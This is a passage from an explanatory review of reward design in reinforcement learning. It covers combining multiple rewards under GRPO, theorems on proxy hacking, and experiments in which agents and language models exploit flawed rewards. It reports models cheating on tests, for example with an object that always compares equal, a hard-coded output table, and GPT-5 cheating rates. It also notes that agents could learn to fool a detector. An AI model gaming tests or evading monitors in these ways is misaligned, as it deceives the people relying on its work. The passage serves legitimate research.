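The two middle rows of the table support them. Doubling the weight on accuracy and using DRBO each gave better results on all three criteria than equal weights did. The equal-weight run therefore failed to find models that score about five points higher on its own objective, the plain average. AMRP's result cannot show this because its plain average is lower, so the best evidence for the argument comes from the baselines.

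A second experiment also fits their explanation. The models answered questions from retrieved passages and earned separate rewards for correctness and for citations. One answer described a government department and cited the right document, but didn't give the name the question asked for. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 38.38 for correctness and 63.69 for citations, while AMRP reached 43.70 and 74.56. AMRP scored higher on both, so its weighted total would be higher under any positive weights.

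Neither explanation fully accounts for the maths results. Hard problems can need more than 3,000 tokens of reasoning, so accuracy conflicts with the other two rewards to some extent whatever the training method. On AIME, the hardest of the three test sets, the AMRP model had the highest accuracy, but only 43% of its answers followed the required format, often because they reached the token limit before finishing. The main results come from single runs, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

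### Variance as a hidden weight

The way GRPO compares answers may be part of the problem. A reward affects training only if it differs between answers in the same group. If all eight answers earn the format point, format has no effect on which of them training reinforces.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that a reward's variance acts as an unintended weight. For independent rewards and large groups, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Suppose two rewards, each given a weight of 1, have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The standard deviation of their sum is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the correlations are about 0.995 and 0.10. The first reward therefore almost completely determines what the model learns, despite the equal weights.

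This also affects rewards that are rarely earned. When 9% of answers are correct, the accuracy reward has a standard deviation of 0.29. If half the answers earn the format reward, its standard deviation is 0.5, so it has more influence even though both rewards run from 0 to 1.

The MO-GRPO method computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them. Two independent rewards then each have a correlation of about 0.71 with the sum, whatever their original scales.

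An experiment compared GRPO with MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more between answers than accuracy scores did. Under GRPO, the Llama-3.2-3B model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and it sometimes produced simple English instead of Japanese. A language model acting as judge rated its output better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, and the judge rated the new output better 68.8% of the time.

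However, the readability score was not a sound reward, since it gave 0.99 to an English sentence in a Japanese translation task. In the follow-up experiment, on translation into Chinese, GRPO produced text in the wrong language 68.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Correcting the readability score fixed most of the problem without any change to how the rewards were combined. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language to the score, the rate under GRPO fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its output 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

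Equal influence can also be the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues point out that safety and style, for example, should not count equally. When they paired a quality score that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO left the model almost where it started. They consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a designer who wanted any improvement would have gained very little from the training.

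### The same sum with a different algorithm

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, and then rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch to keep training stable. They argue that GRPO loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point from each of two rewards. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one point, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer earns both points. In that case GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch rescaling, so the second answer gets more credit for earning both rewards.

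In a maths experiment, a small reasoning model scored 29.8% on AIME before training, and 91.5% of its answers exceeded the 4,000-token limit. Training with GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut the share to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. Both methods used the same rewards and weights, so training with GRPO had again fallen short of an achievable result that was better on both accuracy and length. Averaged over five runs, GDPO also improved both accuracy and format when models learned to call software tools. By mid-2026, other researchers were using it to train a search agent (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026) and a system that rewrites prompts for image generation (*APE*, 2026).

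A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. This failed in the tool-calling task because none of the models' test outputs had the right format, although the models learned to choose tools about as well as under GRPO.

Yuan and colleagues repeated their maths experiment with GDPO and equal weights, and accuracy was 52.54 instead of 37.53. The plain average of the three criteria hardly changed (about 74.9 compared with 75.35). Equal weights therefore give nearly the same score to two models that differ by 15 points in accuracy, which favours the wrong-weights explanation. With PPO, accuracy was 54.34, but only 53.47% of answers followed the required format, so that model may have kept its accuracy partly by learning less of everything else.

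### When the easier reward is the safer bet

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, argue that a sum can favour the wrong behaviour outright, even with perfect training. Their model of the problem has a main reward, such as correctness, an auxiliary one, such as brevity, and two ways of answering:

- A careful answer earns the main reward with probability η + (1 − η)ρ and the auxiliary one with probability η.
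- An easy answer always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the main one with probability η.

Here η is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that a careful answer succeeds otherwise. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the careful answer is correct 91% of the time and the easy one 10%. But the easy answer has the higher average total, 1.10 against 1.01, because it always earns the reward for brevity, while the careful answer sometimes misses the reward for correctness. The gap is always (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so the easy answer scores higher on average unless careful answers always succeed or the two rewards always come together.

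Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO, without sampling noise, ends up giving only easy answers from any starting point. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning one of them. If the designer values correctness nine times as much as brevity, the true reward falls from about 0.83 for careful answers to 0.19 for easy ones.

The proof considers only two ways of answering, and neither reliably earns both rewards. If the model could learn to write short, usually correct answers, their total would be close to 2 and the sum would favour them. Yuan and colleagues assume that such answers exist and that training misses them, so the two papers describe different faults.

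The experiments used auxiliary rewards, including a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on maths. In the last row, an answer earns the brevity reward only if it is correct.

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
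| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Each reward normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| Paid only for both together | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

An answer of nine tokens is just a guess. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty during training, also ended at nine tokens. Different length limits may explain why MO-GRPO failed when GDPO had succeeded with much the same idea. Liu and colleagues allowed GDPO 4,000 tokens, which leaves room to reason. This experiment allowed only 200, and answers from the model rewarded only for correctness averaged more than that.

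The row for a 10% weight shows another fault in GRPO. A long correct answer scores 0.9 and a short wrong one only 0.1. But if all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four are short, the totals are 0.1 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short answers have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A 50% weight would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on length when all the answers in a group have the same correctness score.

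The reward for earning both together gives the clearest case of training getting stuck. Its average value is the last column of the table. Training on it directly raised this average to only 20.5%, while training with the other rule reached 33.2%, so there was a much better policy that the first run did not find.

Some of the auxiliary rewards in these experiments were deliberately flawed. One rewarded negative answers, which are right for only about 5% of the problems, so its failures are weak evidence about sums of sound rewards. A reward for fast programs is a fairer test. When the rewards for speed and correctness were added with equal weight, the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote programs that were fast but wrong, and it solved 9.6% of problems within four attempts. It had solved 17.6% before training and reached 32.5% when trained on correctness alone.

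Each reward is sound in the sense that it measures what it should, and the program measured brevity without error. But adding the rewards assumes that brevity has the same value whether or not the answer is correct. That is false here, because a short correct answer is better than a long correct one, while a short wrong answer is worth nothing to the person who asked.

### Paying for the extras only when the answer is correct

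*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports the same problem with a small model that answers questions by searching a text collection. The reward had five parts. The model earned points when its answer overlapped with the reference answer (measured by F1) and when the answer's words appeared in the passages it had found. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

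By step 1,000 of training, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of test questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

The remedy makes the other four parts depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (credit for using the passages − the three penalties)

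The function σ rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier in front of the bracket is therefore 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking. A run with the plain sum did not fail but did worse, and most of the tests that removed single parts were unfinished. The multiplier also cancels the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so a failed attempt with twenty repeated searches scores the same as one with a single search.

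Dropping the extra rewards was no safer. A run trained on F1 alone collapsed after about 600 steps and made many needless searches. Verma's explanation is that several different rewards are unlikely to all stop giving useful feedback at once.

Li and colleagues use a similar gate, called trust-anchored gating. With their settings, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. To choose the main reward, they train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. This method selected correctness every time. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most does not need this method, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in behaviour does not guarantee a good reward.

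The next table returns to the eight invented answers and gives their advantages under three rules.

| Answer | Number | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add | Extras only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, untidy, too long | 1 | −0.13 | +0.65 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, tidy, short | 4 | +0.94 | +1.62 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, untidy, too long | 3 | −1.21 | −2.38 | −0.38 |

Normalising separately turns the correct answer's advantage positive but still reinforces each tidy wrong answer more. Only the gate removes the shortcut.

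If the one correct answer had been wrong too, every answer would have scored 0 under the gate. All the advantages would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. This is the same flat region that left the epidemic agent without guidance in a large outbreak. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups. Verma warns that a gate on a very hard task can stop learning altogether, and suggests starting with demonstrations, partial credit or easier problems. Still, learning nothing from eight failures does less harm than learning to guess, which is what happens under the plain sum.

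The gate can also relax the secondary objective. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GDPO, making the length reward depend on correctness raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before this change, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had made little difference. Afterwards, lower weights steadily increased the number of long answers, as a designer would expect.

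### Comparisons that would settle the dispute

The test for idle agents, which starts from a competent policy and keeps the reward unchanged, would work here too. Yuan and colleagues could continue training their AMRP model, which has an accuracy of 60.72, on the equal-weight sum. If accuracy held while format and length improved, the sum would be sound and the original run would have got stuck. If accuracy fell and the total rose, the sum itself would favour worse answers. If accuracy and the total both fell, GRPO would be making a good policy worse. The experiment would need several runs, and a version without the division by the standard deviation, which can change the weights' effect.

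Testing a wider range of fixed weights would help show whether adaptive weights are necessary. The highest fixed weight on accuracy that Yuan and colleagues report is double the others. The AMRP model is better than the model trained with that weight only if accuracy matters more than about 3.7 times as much as format or length. Someone who values accuracy that highly would naturally set its fixed weight to 4 or more, and nobody knows yet whether a model trained that way would also reach 60.72.

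The check is simpler for the brevity experiment. The answers of the model trained on the equal sum were almost always short and about 21% correct, so its two rates add up to about 1.2. If the gated model's rates add up to more, training on the sum failed to find a policy that earns a higher reward. If they add up to less, guessing does earn the higher reward. Li and colleagues have already trained both models, so they would only need to score the answers again.

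## Does a stronger optimiser make a flawed reward worse?

Verma's search-based model answered fewer test questions correctly after 1,000 training steps than after 500, even though its reward had risen. If this pattern is general, longer training and larger models will make every flawed reward more dangerous. But a more capable agent may also be better at the intended task, so the same flaw could matter less.

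### What happens to an objective the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete reward eventually does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the reward counts only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another.

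In an invented example, an authority divides a budget of 100 between hospitals and schools. The true value is ln(hospital spending) + ln(school spending), so each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before. The reward counts only the hospital term. The authority starts by spending 20 on hospitals and 80 on schools.

| Hospitals | Schools | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
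| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.38 | 7.38 |
| 95 | 5 | 4.55 | 6.16 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

A weak optimiser that stops halfway leaves the authority better off. A stronger one loses that gain by the time hospitals get 80, and going further leaves the authority worse off than at the start. The last step in the table raises the reward by only 0.04 but lowers the true value by 1.57. As school spending approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

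The proof assumes that the agent keeps increasing the reward until it can go no higher, and that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. In the example, diminishing returns ensure the second condition. If the true value were the sum of the two budgets, moving money between them would not change it.

Finally, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. If a law guaranteed schools 30 units, the agent would stop at 70 for hospitals and the true value would be 7.65, still better than at the start. When all the conditions hold, omitting any attribute causes the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the reward counts, the true value ends up below its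 starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could keep every attribute the reward omits at its present level, though this is hard when nobody has listed them. Or the designer could keep revising the reward so that it always counts the attributes where a unit of resources currently does most good. In the example, the designer would reward hospital spending until the budgets were equal and then stop the agent. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world little between revisions, so a faster optimiser needs more frequent revisions.

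### Why almost any imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies. In their cleaning robot example, a proxy that rewarded cleaning the attic and the bedroom but left out the kitchen was not hackable, but only because the robot either cleaned a room or did not.

Suppose instead that the robot can clean each room with any probability. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. The first policy now scores higher on the proxy, even though its true reward is lower.

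Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can generally be hacked, meaning that some change in policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums both vary across policies and rank them differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy.

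If the agent instead has a fixed, finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding an exception that covers the case of only two policies. With two policies, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, so it cannot be both imperfect and useful.

The theorem does not imply that training will lead to reward hacking, because it counts reversals of any size, including those no agent would encounter. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a policy that did so would count as a reversal because it would score badly on dishes and well on what people want. The theorem also does not account for the optimiser's strength. It rules out an imperfect proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation,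 but it does not show how much optimisation would make a given proxy unsafe.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine proxies that had known faults, using simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The table shows whether the true reward fell.

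| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | Fault | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
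| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly as the networks grew. Wrong weights lowered it in one case out of four, wrong measures in three out of four, and wrong scope in the only case tested. These counts do not show that wrong weights are a milder fault, because Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight, and a larger error might have done more damage.

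One entry marked "No", the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, also needs a qualification. With longer training, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell. The table probably records only the effect of network size. Counting this case would bring the total to six out of nine, and the total for wrong weights to two out of four.

Pan and colleagues strengthened agents in two other ways. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Giving the epidemic agent better information, through more random testing, had a similar but smaller effect. In both cases, a designer who watched only the proxy would have seen nothing unusual.

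### What the larger networks did

On the highway, agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped cars on the ramp to keep the main road moving. Extending the trend in the small networks' results would not have predicted this change.

The epidemic agent could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions each day. With a larger network, it tightened restrictions earlier, before intensive care began to fill. This kept the number of patients and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this policy as a failure because their true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people who see no sign of an outbreak. Degenerate behaviour can therefore include acting too soon as well as failing to act. But an official who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger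 network's policy.

The glucose result is open to the same objection. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which many doctors would call better treatment. The treatment scored worse because the true reward was the patient's expected spending, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. *Correlated Proxies* swaps the roles in its glucose task, making cost the proxy and health the true objective. How much harm a strong optimiser does in these simulations therefore depends partly on which reward the experimenters call the true one.

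Larger networks helped in Riverraid when the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Their planes flew more skilfully and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more points. Some agents exploited the simulator bug that halted the plane at the start, but Pan and colleagues do not link this to network size.

### Why a positive correlation gave no protection

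Hacking occurred even with proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs, for an early version of each agent and a fully trained one. It was positive in most cases and, among the tasks they tested, negative only for the highway with average speed as the proxy. The correlation was lower after training but still high. The pairs of proxy and true reward with the highest correlation showed no hacking, while those with a negative correlation showed the most.

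An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 policies have proxy scores from 1 to 100. Each policy's true value equals its proxy score, except that the policy scoring 100 has a true value of 0. The correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.94. An optimiser tries some of the policies at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| Policies tried | Average true value of the one it keeps |
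|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 81.8 |
| 50 | 49.0 |
| 100 | 0 |

The one bad policy hardly affects the correlation, but a thorough search always picks it. Some search is much better than none here, and the best amount depends on how rare the exceptions are, which the designer usually doesn't know. (The penalty for leaving a reference policy limits the search for the same reason.)

### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

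If the change is sudden, a designer would want an automatic warning. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, usually from a smaller network with a reasonable true reward. A detector measures the distance between the two policies' action probabilities at regular steps in a run, then outputs either the average distance or its range.

The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

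| Proxy | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector works well in every case, and a designer who doesn't know what is wrong with the reward can't tell which to use. A version that averaged a different distance scored 45.2% on the epidemic test, slightly worse than guessing. The scores are also rough. Pairing each of the 6 problematic policies in the epidemic test with each of the other 7 gives only 42 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 2.4 percentage points.

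This kind of detector looks for unusual behaviour, so it can flag a policy that is unusual because it is better. If a designer trained an agent to avoid triggering the detector, the agent might learn to fool it. Pan and colleagues warn that detectors would have to withstand this.

### Language models that exploit more as they grow

The networks in the 2022 study were tiny compared with language models, and later experiments have given mixed results. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed that larger models trained on a flawed reward began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it. They trained seven models from three families on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, one of which was to return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects.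 A complete set of tests gave the true score but was not used in training.

A model with 14 billion parameters would have been useful if training had stopped near step 100, but longer training made it worse. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around that step and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. By the end, about 65% of its answers did well on the flawed tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

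*Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning increased exploitation in every model tested, and that larger models and those specialised in coding were more vulnerable. But its comparison on a second coding benchmark covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks substantially more often.

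*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave trained models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer tested, cheated on 54% of one set of realistic software tasks. But capability alone did not determine how often a model cheated. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7, and on a simpler set of tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%.

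### Language models that exploit less as they grow

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend. Given an image, their models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The flawed reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model then judged the results.

| Parameters | Outputs judged to be reward hacking |
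|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

The flawed reward did less damage in larger models, but even at the largest size, 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of outputs were worse than those the same model gave before reinforcement learning. Adding a check against reference answers reduced this to 26.4% and made the average output slightly better than before reinforcement learning.

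Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms on an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. In the smallest model, the RLOO algorithm raised the reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Across the sizes tested, the judge classed 67% to 68% of outputs as hacking after RLOO, and 48% to 53% after GRPO. The algorithm that raised the extreme reward fastest therefore led to more exploitation, even though larger models had exploited the ordinary flawed reward less.

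*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking. Some of it certainly was, such as a "compiler" that stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. But a weak programmer making an honest effort would also fail some hidden tests, so the weaker models' larger gap may partly reflect a lack of skill.

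The gap remained when agents had more steps to improve their programs, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a third pattern when it trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak model marked the answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger judges checked the marks. Larger models scored higher with the panel, but the share of newly earned marks that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate during training at all three sizes.

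### Why the results differ

"Stronger" can mean a more capable model or more optimisation of the same model. The evidence that more optimisation makes the problem worse is fairly consistent. Longer training eventually did harm in Riverraid and in the coding experiment, and more reinforcement learning was associated with more exploitation in the DeepSeek comparison. Results on model size are mixed. Summarising earlier experiments, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) says only that stronger optimisation and more capable models "can widen the gap" between proxy and intended rewards.

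Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement about size. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. A more capable model can solve more tasks without cheating, so it may cheat less for that reason alone. On tasks that are hard even for that model, it might cheat as much as a weaker one, or more.

Another factor is how often a model uses a loophole before training begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly changes how often existing behaviours occur. If a model uses a loophole in one answer out of 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will contain an example for training to reinforce, compared with about 34% if it uses the loophole in one answer out of 20. Larger models may have learned more loopholes, but their earlier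 training may also have made them less likely to use them.

It could also matter whether honest work can earn the full reward. A correct program passes every visible test in *SpecBench*, so a skilled agent can succeed honestly. On the highway, blocking the ramp gave a higher average speed than even the most skilled merging could. This doesn't explain everything, because a correct program would also have passed the flawed tests used by Beigi and colleagues, and their 14-billion-parameter model still learned to cheat. However, the loopholes may have been much easier to learn than the solutions, since these were competition problems.

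### An experiment that would settle it

Part of the disagreement is about what "worse" means. The invented scores below are true rewards for a small model and a large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 70 |
| After training on the flawed reward | 40 | 60 |
| After training on the true reward | 50 | 80 |

After training on the flawed reward, the large model scores 60 and the small one 40. But that training raised the small model's score by 10 points and lowered the large one's by 10. Training on the true reward instead gives scores 10 points higher for the small model and 20 points higher for the large one. Capability therefore appears to help if a study reports only final scores, and to hurt if it reports only the points lost to the flaw.

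A good experiment would therefore measure all three rows. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes close. It turns a set of written rules into a program that scores every answer exactly, then degrades the scoring in seven ways. A 4-billion-parameter model trains on each degraded version while the exact program records the true reward at every step. A control model trains on the exact reward. With one degraded version, the model lost true reward in every repeated run, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them.

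Repeating this with several sizes from one model family would separate the effect of size from the effect of longer training. The experimenters would need to match task difficulty to each model and record how often it used the loophole at the start. If the harm from the flaw still grew with size after these adjustments, capability itself would be making the reward more dangerous. If the harm stayed level, the earlier differences probably came from the tasks and from how often the models used the loophole at the start. The same design would suit an epidemic simulator, where small networks take little compute to train and the experimenters can write down a true reward that includes political cost, then remove part of it.
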